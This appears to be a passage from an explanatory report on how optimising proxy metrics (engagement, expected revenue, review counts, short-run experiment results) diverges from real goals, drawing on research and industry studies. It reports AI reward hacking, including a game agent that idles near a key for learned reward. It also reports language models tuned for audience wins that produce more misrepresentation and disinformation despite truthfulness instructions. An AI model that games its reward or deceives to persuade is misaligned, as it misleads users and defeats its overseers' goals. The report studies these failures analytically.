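| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
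| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Between the first and second rows, the proxy rises from 2 to 10 and utility rises with it, although diversity and well-being are already falling. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. Raising the proxy by the last 1%, from 14 to 14.14, uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

Because of the squares, the diversity lost for each extra unit of revenue rises from roughly a seventh of a unit at the start to about seven units by the third row. The proxy gives diversity no weight, so the software makes both trades.

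Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't solve this. The four attributes are interchangeable in the model, so completely optimising any pair leads to a final utility of 14.14.

### What the theorems require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes but omits at least one valued attribute. If the software's changes converge to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute such as diversity were still above its minimum, the software could reduce it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

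This alone doesn't prove harm, since the floor might be high enough to be acceptable. If diversity and well-being could never fall below 3, fully optimising revenue and engagement would lead to about (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), with a utility of 18.8, which is below the maximum of 20 but well above the initial 16. With a floor of 1, utility would end at exactly 16, the same as at the start.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact* (closed and bounded). Then for any incomplete proxy and any chosen level of utility, however low, there is some floor low enough that full optimisation pushes utility down to that level or below. If the set isn't compact for some level, this guarantee fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain compactness loosely as meaning that changing the world too much in any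 direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, under suitable technical conditions when each attribute brings less and less extra utility for the resources it uses.

Both theorems assume the software keeps optimising until it can't raise the proxy any further. A shop that tests a few small changes each month and then stops may never get past the second row of the table. The theorems also don't establish how long the decline takes.

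*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the model considers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. A proxy could instead respond to every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such proxies can also be disastrous.

They also show that one wrong value can be enough to make software choose the worst option when it searches for the best one. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction and the software can set the switches in four ways. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. An imperfect set of values could match the first three exactly but give the collision 1.0. Software that optimised those values strongly enough would choose the collision.

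This proves that such a proxy can pass a test of average agreement, but not that training is likely to produce one. Product rankings also have some protection that the junction lacks, because a shop that wrongly puts one terrible product first wastes a place on the page but still shows the other products. The danger is greater when the system chooses only one option, such as the single answer a shopping assistant reads aloud.

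### Revising the proxy at intervals

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the extra shared resource the increase uses. In the recommender example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start, it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement quality, and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designer should begin with revenue and engagement quality.

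By Theorem 3, small enough improvements in a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes will raise total utility. The designer checks the sensitivities again at regular intervals and picks a new set of attributes. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the software would move towards (5, 5, 5, 5), where all the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If it overshot, diversity and well-being would become the most sensitive attributes and go into the next proxy.

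The guarantee holds only if the software is efficient, meaning it reduces diversity only to gain revenue or engagement. Without that assumption, the software might destroy a lot of diversity for almost no revenue before the first review, and the designer could rule out a loss only by switching the software off immediately. The designer must also review the software often enough that it changes the world only slightly between reviews.

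Another approach is to prevent the software from changing anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. In the example, this would achieve nothing because, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement already use all the remaining capacity. Utility would stay at 16.

Combining the two approaches does better. At each step, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the others fixed. The service could first trade diversity for revenue and reach, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement quality and reach, which gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure converges to the best outcome.

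The remedies that revise the proxy all depend on knowing how much each attribute currently matters, including well-being, which the designer left out because it was hard to measure. Measuring it for this purpose is easier, because a service can survey a few thousand users each quarter instead of predicting how every post will affect every user. But without at least occasional measurements of well-being, nobody knows when to change the proxy.

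### Workers with limited hours

Economists had found a similar problem in pay schemes. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a *multitask model* of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the employer pays for the measurable tasks, the employee moves effort to them from the others, even without cheating or doing the measured work badly.

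Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the model for AI systems. An agent, human or artificial, divides a limited amount of effort between tasks. Each task has a true importance and may also carry a reward. The agent gives each measured task a weight of

λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true importance

and each unmeasured task a weight of only (1 − λ) × true importance. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward, as opposed to the employer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

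Suppose a salesperson has 10 hours to divide between signing up customers and checking that the product suits them. Each task produces the square root of the hours spent on it, and each has an importance of 1. The best split is 5 hours each, for a total of 4.47. If the firm pays a bonus with a weight of 1 for sign-ups and λ is 0.5, the salesperson gives signing up a weight of 1 and checking a weight of 0.5, and so spends 8 hours signing people up and 2 checking. The total falls to 4.24, 5% below the best. As λ rises towards 1, nearly all 10 hours go to signing people up and the total approaches 3.16, 29% below the best.

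The hours play the same role here as the limit on the sum of squares in the recommender example. The main difference is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's software optimises only the proxy, while a salesperson may still care somewhat about customers. An incomplete bonus does less damage when λ is smaller.

Wang and Huang also point out that the agent can neglect even a task that the employer measures, if the reward for it is small compared with its importance. A marketplace that adds customer satisfaction to its ranking score with only a tiny weight can therefore still largely neglect satisfaction.

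They call the distortion inevitable, but their proof compares the agent's choices with a perfect division of effort, and nearly any real arrangement falls short of that standard. Suppose the salesperson would otherwise have worked only 4 hours, split evenly, and produced 2.83. A bonus that led the salesperson to work 10 hours, split 8 to 2, would be a clear improvement, even though a smaller share of the effort would go to checking.

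### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Besides giving some outcome too little weight, a proxy can go wrong by rewarding progress towards an outcome. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. They show that even a slight tendency to reward a means as if it were an end can lead to the worst possible result.

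The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and a system that tries to leave has only a small probability of succeeding at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

A job site's revenue is one example. Suppose a person settled in a job has a 1% chance each week of starting to look for another. A week of applications counts as a loss of 1 unit, for the time and worry, and being hired counts as a gain of 100 units, after which the person settles down again. If each search leads straight to a job, the person gains a long-run average of 0.97 units a week.

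Now suppose employers pay the site for each application, and the site's ranking score gives 5 points for a week of applications. The engineers add 100 points for a hire, 20 times as much, so that the score also counts what users came for. If the site gets a person hired promptly, it averages only 1.03 points a week, because it then waits about two years for that person to return. If it keeps showing the person jobs that are tempting but out of reach, it collects 5 points every week. Even with the credit for hires, the policy that scores best keeps the person applying forever, at an average of −1 unit a week.

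In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is roughly the total reward expected from then on, compared with the average. The intermediate state has a poor immediate reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem generalises the mistake to proxies that blend the true reward with this value, for example 99% reward and 1% value. For any fixed blend, however small the share of value, the policy that maximises the proxy will stay in the intermediate state forever if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

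A reward learned from people's choices can mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may want to be healthy, and common methods can't tell which. In one experiment with the computer game Montezuma's Revenge, software trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because the reward gave it credit indefinitely for being close to the key.

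Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example, and say that their definition of a blend is probably too strict for real settings. The example's intermediate state also doesn't allow for a job seeker leaving a useless site. The researchers expect trouble where the goal can't recur often but a step towards it can be repeated easily. Job sites and dating services fit that description, since a successful customer may not return for years. A grocer is in a better position, because someone who likes the food will need more next week, so revenue and satisfaction recur together.

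### When do the proxy and the goal rise together?

Optimising an incomplete proxy is fairly safe while there is still slack, meaning that a system can raise the score without giving up anything else. It can also improve a badly run service a lot. If the recommender service started at (3, 3, 3, 3), it would be using only 36 of its 100 units of capacity. It could raise revenue and engagement quality to about 6.4 each before diversity or well-being had to fall. Even optimising the proxy completely would raise its utility from 12 to 14.14.

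*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post on when these failures arise, argues that most real organisations have little slack. People quickly agree to changes that improve one outcome and harm none. The remaining options are trade-offs that departments argue about, so improving one measure further must worsen another. The argument is plausible but probably goes too far. Better technology can create new slack, and Walmart's change to its sponsored search, which improved both relevance and basket additions, suggests that even a large and much-tested system can have some left.

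Limiting the optimiser's capabilities also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this as "Goldilocks' Law". Some proxy improves on present results, however little information the designer supplies about the true goal, as long as the system's capabilities are limited enough and some available policies are better than others. The same proxy can lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe.

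The safest case is one where a choice can affect the goal only through the proxy. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the story of Soviet factories that managers judged by the number of nails they made, and that produced huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. The number of nails is a bad guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but worse ones. It is a good guide to choosing how many identical machines to run, because an extra machine adds nails without changing their size or strength.

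An online shop can apply the same test to expected revenue. It can reasonably repair broken product pages in order of lost sales, as long as a repair only lets people buy what they had already chosen. But ranking products by expected revenue also changes what people choose, and so how many of them return what they buy.

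## How do people and automated tools change a proxy once it decides rank?

A proxy that tracks a valued outcome well when a firm adopts it can track it badly a year later, even if nobody edits the formula. Once a score decides who gets seen, sellers, users and the firm's own staff have reasons to change what it measures.

### Sellers and the price of a higher score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and changes what Jury will see only if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. In the paper's example, a school bases admissions on the number of books in a pupil's home, because that number correlates highly with success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

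Suppose a marketplace puts products on its first page if they have at least 50 reviews, because such products have seldom disappointed buyers. A place there is worth $200 to a seller, and a fake review costs $5. A seller will buy up to 39 fakes, which cost $195, so products with only 11 genuine reviews now reach the first page.

The marketplace can respond by raising the threshold to 89. A seller with 50 genuine reviews will still buy the missing 39, but a seller with 49 would have to spend the full $200 and would gain nothing. The first page again holds exactly the products with at least 50 genuine reviews. However, some honest sellers now have to buy fakes to keep their places. The marketplace also has to know what a fake costs to set the threshold.

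Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. For costs in general, even getting close is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal. In tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was rough. Hardt and colleagues don't think secrecy is a reliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results.

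The model measures Jury's accuracy against Contestant's original state, so it counts every change as gaming, even when a seller has improved. A hotel can raise its rating by repairing its showers or by offering guests a free drink for five stars, but only the repair gives guests a better stay. If the drinks cost much less for the same gain, the rating will mostly encourage hotels to offer drinks.

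Platforms sometimes try to write this distinction into their rules. In March 2026, Facebook said it would demote posts that make only "low-value changes" to someone else's work, such as adding a border or changing a video's speed (ProPakistani, 2026). It can still recommend videos that transform the material.

### Copied posts on Facebook

Copying posts that people have already responded to is an easy way to get engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook finding, reported by Jeff Allen, one of their co-authors, about popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users. Administrators outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, and their main tactic was to repost content that had already drawn high engagement. According to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021),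 Allen's report found that these administrators ran all 15 of the leading pages for Christian Americans, 10 of the 15 for Black Americans and 4 of the 12 for Native Americans.

Page owners could get high engagement by copying other people's posts, without using fake likes. High engagement on original posts suggests that a page owner understands their audience, but on copied posts it shows only that the posts did well for somebody else. A system that ranks by engagement can't distinguish the two cases unless it also records where a post came from.

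Similar problems continued after the report. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which 60% to 80% of Facebook's 20 most-viewed links and posts over 2021 and 2022 failed a basic quality check, for example because the account was anonymous or the post was unoriginal. Facebook has since announced that accounts that repeatedly repost other people's work will reach fewer people and temporarily lose access to payments. In the first half of 2025, its parent company, Meta, acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Cracks Down on Facebook Users Who Steal and Repost Others’ Photos* (2025). That figure doesn't include any such accounts that Meta missed.

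### Users who rate for effect

Users know that their clicks affect what they see next. Someone who wants more posts about a niche hobby may like every one of them, including the dull ones, so a like stops measuring how much that person enjoyed the post. Some users also try to influence other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose.

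The theoretical model concerns *collaborative filtering*, in which a system predicts one user's tastes from the ratings of similar users. The system can learn only a limited number of patterns from the ratings, so it keeps the strongest and drops the rest. If most users like popular items and a few like niche ones, the system may drop the minority's tastes altogether and recommend popular items to everyone.

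When a recommender system fails to detect a minority's tastes, a group of mainstream users can fix this by agreeing to overrate a niche item. They have to raise its ratings enough for the system to start detecting those tastes, but not so far that it wrongly classifies the group as people who like niche items. Fedorova and colleagues prove that between these limits, and under further conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform can also gain, because the extra ratings count as engagement.

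They also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. The group was 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books, which is more people than most real campaigns could recruit. Each member added a few niche books or authors to their record. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little effect on overall accuracy.

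In this case the false ratings make the data a less accurate record of each person's taste but improve the outcome the data were supposed to serve. A group of sellers could use the same method to promote a bad book, so a platform can't assume that coordinated rating is either harmful or harmless.

### Product teams and the seven-day metric

A firm's own staff can also make a proxy stop predicting the outcome it stands for. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, where one participant gave an example of "metric gaming". In the example, a platform finds from old experiments that changes that raised engagement at 7 days also tended to raise it at 60 days. A team then raises the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days.

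Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra half point on day 60, because improving the product raised both. Weekly notifications then raise the share of users active on day 7 by 4 points, so the old ratio predicts a 2-point gain on day 60. But the notifications arrive on days 56 and 63, so if people open the app only when one arrives, the gain on day 60 is zero.

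Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If managers launch whatever raises the 7-day figure, they will launch some features that affect only that figure along with the real improvements, even if nobody intends to.

The workshop's participants generally agreed that a short-run metric predicts long-run results well only for experiments of the same kind as those that established the link. Even within one kind, the link can go out of date as teams try new things, so a platform has to keep checking it. At least one participant thought broader metrics could work across kinds of experiment. The notification example is an illustration, and the participants didn't estimate how often teams do this.

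### Training on the system's own rankings

Rankings also determine which data the system collects. Suppose a new product would sell to 5% of the people who see it. The chance that its first 20 views bring no sales is about 36%. If the shop then moves the product to the bottom of the list, hardly anyone sees it again, and its record stays at 0 sales from 20 views. A product that was lucky in its first 20 views goes to the top, where many more people see it and its measured sales rate soon falls to its true level. The system therefore corrects its overestimates much faster than its underestimates.

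Ranking by a proxy also makes it hard to tell from the logs whether the proxy works. Cunningham and colleagues warn that when a ranking uses both engagement and quality, data on the posts people saw can misrepresent how the two are related. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are high quality, and the two traits are unrelated. If a feed shows every post with at least one of these traits, half of its engaging posts will be high quality, and all of its unengaging posts will be. An analyst who looks only at the feed will conclude that engaging posts tend to be lower quality.

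Sigerson and colleagues point out that some algorithms keep learning from the data they collect, so they change without any work by engineers. By the end of a year-long experiment, a firm may be testing a different algorithm from the one it started with.

### AI agents that tune a search engine

Product teams can now automate part of their search for a higher score. *PEAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks, to tune an e-commerce search engine. Engineers set the goal and decide what the agents may change, such as how many shopping results can appear close together. The agents propose settings, read the test results and revise their hypotheses.

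Each proposal first runs on copies of live search requests, and shoppers don't see the results. A model estimates how well each ranked list would do on the firm's objective, such as orders. A proposal advances only if the whole confidence interval for its estimated effect lies above zero. A person must approve the change before any shopper sees it. It then goes through two live tests on randomly assigned shoppers, one lasting hours and the other days.

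Across three tasks, the agents ran 454 test groups on copied requests, and 13 proposals advanced. With the usual 95% confidence intervals, about 11 of 454 useless changes would pass by chance. Chance could therefore explain most of the 13, which is one reason the live tests matter.

*PEAR* traces two proposals from one task through all the stages:

| Proposal | Model's estimate for orders | Orders in the short live test | Orders per daily user in the long live test |
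|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45.88% | +15.48% | +2.73% |
| B | +61.64% | +29.76% | +2.16% |

The model predicted the right direction for these two, but the shrinking percentages don't show how much it overestimated, because the stages used different measures and conditions. In another task, six proposals advanced during the first two phases of the search, but neither phase produced a significant gain in the long live test. The agents then widened their search, and a later proposal raised orders per daily user by 3.30%.

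In a separate comparison, the model's predicted average number of orders was within 3.5% of the actual average. This is weak evidence that it can rank proposals, because a model can predict the average well and still be wrong about the effect of a particular change. The live tests address that problem for orders, but the published results include no figures for refunds or satisfaction, so a setting that increased sales of unsuitable products could still pass.

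### Language models tuned to win customers

Automation also makes gaming cheaper for sellers. If the price of a fake review in the marketplace example fell from $5 to $1, a seller could afford 199, and even a threshold of 89 would admit products with no genuine reviews. Language models can also write many versions of an advert and learn which ones people choose.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what a model learns from this kind of competition. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions. In a variant called *text feedback*,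 they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

They tested the tuned models on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o compared each text with its source and flagged false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against the untuned model | Texts flagged before tuning | Texts flagged after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
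| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the tuned model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models also used populist language more often in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media task. El and Zou report that these problems arose even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

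The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The study involved no actual purchases, so the "increase in sales" is the number of percentage points by which the tuned model's win rate exceeded 50%.

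El and Zou tested one tuned model on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the tuned Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. The tuning therefore made the descriptions more persuasive to people as well, although this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

The evidence that winning requires deception is weaker. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details, the models trained with text feedback won by larger average margins on all three tasks. Across both training methods, election disinformation didn't rise on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%, but misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%.

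El and Zou note that real customers can use outside knowledge to penalise invented details, which might also discourage some of these false claims. Their simulated shoppers never received the watch case, so they couldn't find out that it wasn't silicone and then return it or leave a bad review.

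## When does expected revenue mislead a firm about its own results?

Expected revenue can mislead even a firm that cares only about money. The figure includes sales that would have happened without the firm doing anything, and it usually covers only money that comes in soon after a click or a call. A sales team that relies on it can spend its time on customers who needed no persuading, and a website can add adverts that raise revenue this month but lower it next year.

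### Sales that would have happened anyway

Any of the three leads that the sales team's software ranked might buy without a call. Suppose the team knew how likely that was:

| Lead | Chance of buying if contacted | Chance of buying if not | Deal value | Expected revenue | Incremental revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
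| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $7,200 |

The leads rank A, B, C by expected revenue and A, C, B by incremental revenue. If the team has time for only one call, it loses nothing, because A is first in both rankings. If it has time for two, the software chooses A and B, which adds $9,000, but calling A and C would add $15,200.

This mistake would not show up in the sales records. Half of the customers like B sign after a call, the highest rate of the three types, so calling them looks like the team's most successful work. A manager who judged salespeople by the share of their calls that end in a sale would reward those who called the customers whose decisions they affected least.

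The costs of refunds and support change the order again. Lead A's expected later costs were $5,000 with a 0.30 chance of closing, or about $16,700 for each deal that closes. A call raises A's chance of buying by 0.20, so it adds about $3,300 in expected later costs. A call adds $50 for B and $400 for C. After subtracting these costs, a call to C is worth $6,800, a call to A about $4,700 and a call to B $950. C, which the software ranked last, should therefore come first, provided that customers who needed a call cost as much to support as those who didn't.

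*Targeting customers under response-dependent costs* (2020) calls people like B "natural responders" and points out that ranking by predicted behaviour favours them. Expected revenue would still give the right order if a call multiplied every lead's chance of buying by the same number. If it doubled all three chances, for example, half of each lead's expected revenue would be incremental. The order can be wrong when some people are much easier to persuade than others.

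### Customers at risk of leaving

Firms that sell subscriptions have a similar problem when they try to reduce *churn*, the share of customers who leave in a given period. They usually predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them an offer. Even when the prediction is accurate, a firm can target the wrong people, because some of them have already decided to leave.

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) compared this practice with ranking customers by how much an offer would change their chance of leaving. Her data came from two field experiments. A wireless company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their phones, and a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal notices. She trained a model on the results and the customers' past records to predict who would respond.

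Ranking customers by their response to retention efforts reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with ranking them by their risk of leaving, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

Neither firm ran the two rankings side by side. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, describes the comparison as a simulation on data from the experiments. The simulation can still estimate what each ranking would have achieved, because the offers were assigned at random. Suppose a firm sends an offer to a random half of 10,000 customers, and an analyst wants to test a rule that would pick 3,000 of them. About 1,500 of those 3,000 already received the offer and 1,500 didn't, so the difference in churn between the two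 groups estimates what the rule would have achieved. The analyst needs to test the rule on different customers from those used to build it, or the estimate will be too optimistic. The firms' results apply only to the offers they tested, and a different gift might have appealed to the customers at highest risk.

An offer can drive customers away. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes another randomised study, of 65,000 mobile phone users in South America, in which the operator encouraged customers to switch to plans that better suited their usage. The researchers expected the advice to keep customers. Instead, 10% of the group that received it left within three months, compared with 6% of the control group. Perhaps the message prompted some people to think about a contract they would otherwise have left alone.

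*Segment Discovery* (2024) found a similar pattern at an e-commerce company that sent a random group of customers a message about its other services. Customers whose predicted chance of staying was above 0.6 barely responded. The message tended to make those with lower scores more likely to leave, so a campaign aimed at high-risk customers would have reached the people it was most likely to drive away.

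*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) reports that another firm ranked customers by predicted response, targeted 30% of them, and cut churn from 9% to 7.8%, which the firm valued at about $8.8 million in revenue. This example doesn't show how much the firm would have saved by ranking customers by churn risk instead.

### Choosing which students to remind

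In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 texted and emailed randomly chosen community college students reminders to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used data on more than 53,000 of these students to study which ones the university should remind if it could remind only some.

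Reminders worked best when they went first to students with a middling likelihood of applying on their own. Starting with the most likely students also worked well, but starting with the least likely, who seem to need the most help, did very poorly. For one year of the experiment, the researchers estimate that reminding half of the students under their preferred rule would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with about 50% for a random half.

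One of their models helps explain why. In it, a reminder multiplies every student's *odds* of applying (the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying) by the same number. If that number is 1.65, a student with a 5% chance rises to 8%, one with a 50% chance rises to 62%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 97%. The student in the middle gains 12 percentage points, while the other two gain 3 and 2.

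The study also shows that a firm can't rely on every estimate of incremental effects. Athey and colleagues first used a *causal forest*, which repeatedly divides people into groups and, within each group, compares those who got the reminder with those who didn't. It did better than choosing students at random, but its estimates were noisy. The simpler model, which used only each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, did substantially better.

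A difference between two groups is harder to estimate than the level in either group. If 40% of 1,000 students apply, the standard error of that share (its typical error from chance) is about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is large compared with an effect of 6 points. Smaller groups make the standard error larger.

A firm without a large experiment may therefore do better with a sensible guess about which customers are undecided than with an elaborate model of who will respond, but only if the guess is right. In the student data, the rule of helping those least likely to apply seemed sensible, but it was the worst of the rules based on predicted applications.

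### Offers that cost money

Even a perfect ranking by incremental sales can lose money when an offer costs more for some customers than for others. Suppose a shop makes $60 on each sale, before the cost of a $10 voucher, and customers use the voucher whenever they buy:

| Customer | Chance of buying with voucher | Chance of buying without | Added profit before voucher | Expected voucher cost | Net gain |
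|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.90 | 0.80 | $6.00 | $9.00 | −$3.00 |
| Eli | 0.15 | 0.06 | $5.40 | $1.50 | $3.90 |

The voucher raises Dana's chance of buying slightly more than Eli's, but most of its expected cost for Dana is a discount on a purchase she would have made anyway. The shop should send the voucher to Eli, not Dana.

*Targeting customers under response-dependent costs* criticises the common practice of ranking customers by their response and contacting a fixed share from the top, because it ignores costs when setting the size of the campaign. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* includes the cost of an offer and the customer's later payments in its model, then ranks customers by the profit the offer would add. In two field experiments, this approach made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

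### Adverts that users learn to ignore

A firm can measure incremental revenue correctly for two weeks and still misjudge the year, because customers take time to change their habits. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break advertising revenue into parts:

revenue = sessions × adverts per session × clicks per advert × payment per click

Adding adverts raises the second term immediately. The other terms may fall later if users learn to ignore adverts, if they visit less often, or if advertisers pay less for clicks that bring them few customers.

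Suppose a website has 1,000 sessions a day and shows three adverts in each. Users click 2% of the adverts, and each click brings in $0.50, so revenue is $30 a day. The site then moves to four adverts per session. The click rate immediately drops to 1.8%, but daily revenue rises to $36. Six months later, the click rate is 1.5% and there are 950 sessions a day, so daily revenue is $28.50, less than before the change.

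Google developed a way to measure the part of this that comes from users' habits. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call a growing tendency to ignore adverts *ads blindness*, and the opposite *ads sightedness*. They couldn't measure either just by tracking click rates in a long experiment, because the two groups saw different adverts. Even small changes in the immediate effect of those adverts, caused by the season or other updates, could hide the slower change in users.

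They solved this by showing both groups the same adverts after the experiment, in what they call a *post-period*. If people who had seen more adverts for three months still clicked less when everybody saw the same page, the cause had to be the adverts they had seen earlier. A similar comparison before the experiment confirmed that the groups had started out alike.

The post-period yields results only after the experiment ends, so the team added a second comparison. Each day, the software picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally saw the old adverts, and showed them the new ones for that day only. These browsers and the long-term test group saw the same adverts on the same day, but only the test group had had time to get used to them. The difference between the two groups' click rates tracked the change in habits day by day.

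In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tested ten changes to the number of adverts and the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, fast at first and then more slowly. They report that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the adverts users had already seen or clicked, measured by how relevant the adverts were and how good the pages behind them were.

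As a result, Google changed the ranking formula in its advert auction in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing each advert, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after a click. It later also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

This is a company's account of its own product, but the design is strong and Google acted on the results at some commercial risk. The model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements has less support than the experiments. Each study usually took about three months, so the team had few studies to build the model from, and it found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changing the quality of adverts. Because the experiments assigned browsers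 to groups, they also couldn't measure how advertisers responded.

### Smaller changes at LinkedIn and larger ones at Pandora

LinkedIn used nearly the same method but found less to worry about. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between adverts in the mobile app's feed from three to nine (the normal setting was six). About a million members stayed on each setting for three months, while a much larger group saw each setting only occasionally.

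Members who regularly saw more adverts became less willing to click on them, and the extra revenue shrank over time. But these slower changes were much smaller than the immediate effects, and more adverts still brought in more revenue, with some exceptions. The experiment may understate the slower changes, because members saw the normal number of adverts on LinkedIn's website and most of the effects were still growing after three months. The least active members changed the most, probably because they needed longer to notice.

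Pandora, a music streaming service, ran a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts that listeners heard. Goli and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The experiment also tested cheaper methods that estimate long-run effects from ordinary usage records. These methods often gave biased estimates, and some estimates got the direction of the effect wrong.

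A short test can lead a firm to the wrong decision if an effect grows after the test ends. Suppose extra adverts raise a music service's revenue per hour of listening by 5%, but reduce listening by 3% after two months and by 6% after a year. Total revenue would be up by about 1.9% at two months and down by 1.3% at a year. A test that stopped at two months would correctly show that listening had fallen, but the service would still make the wrong choice about the adverts.

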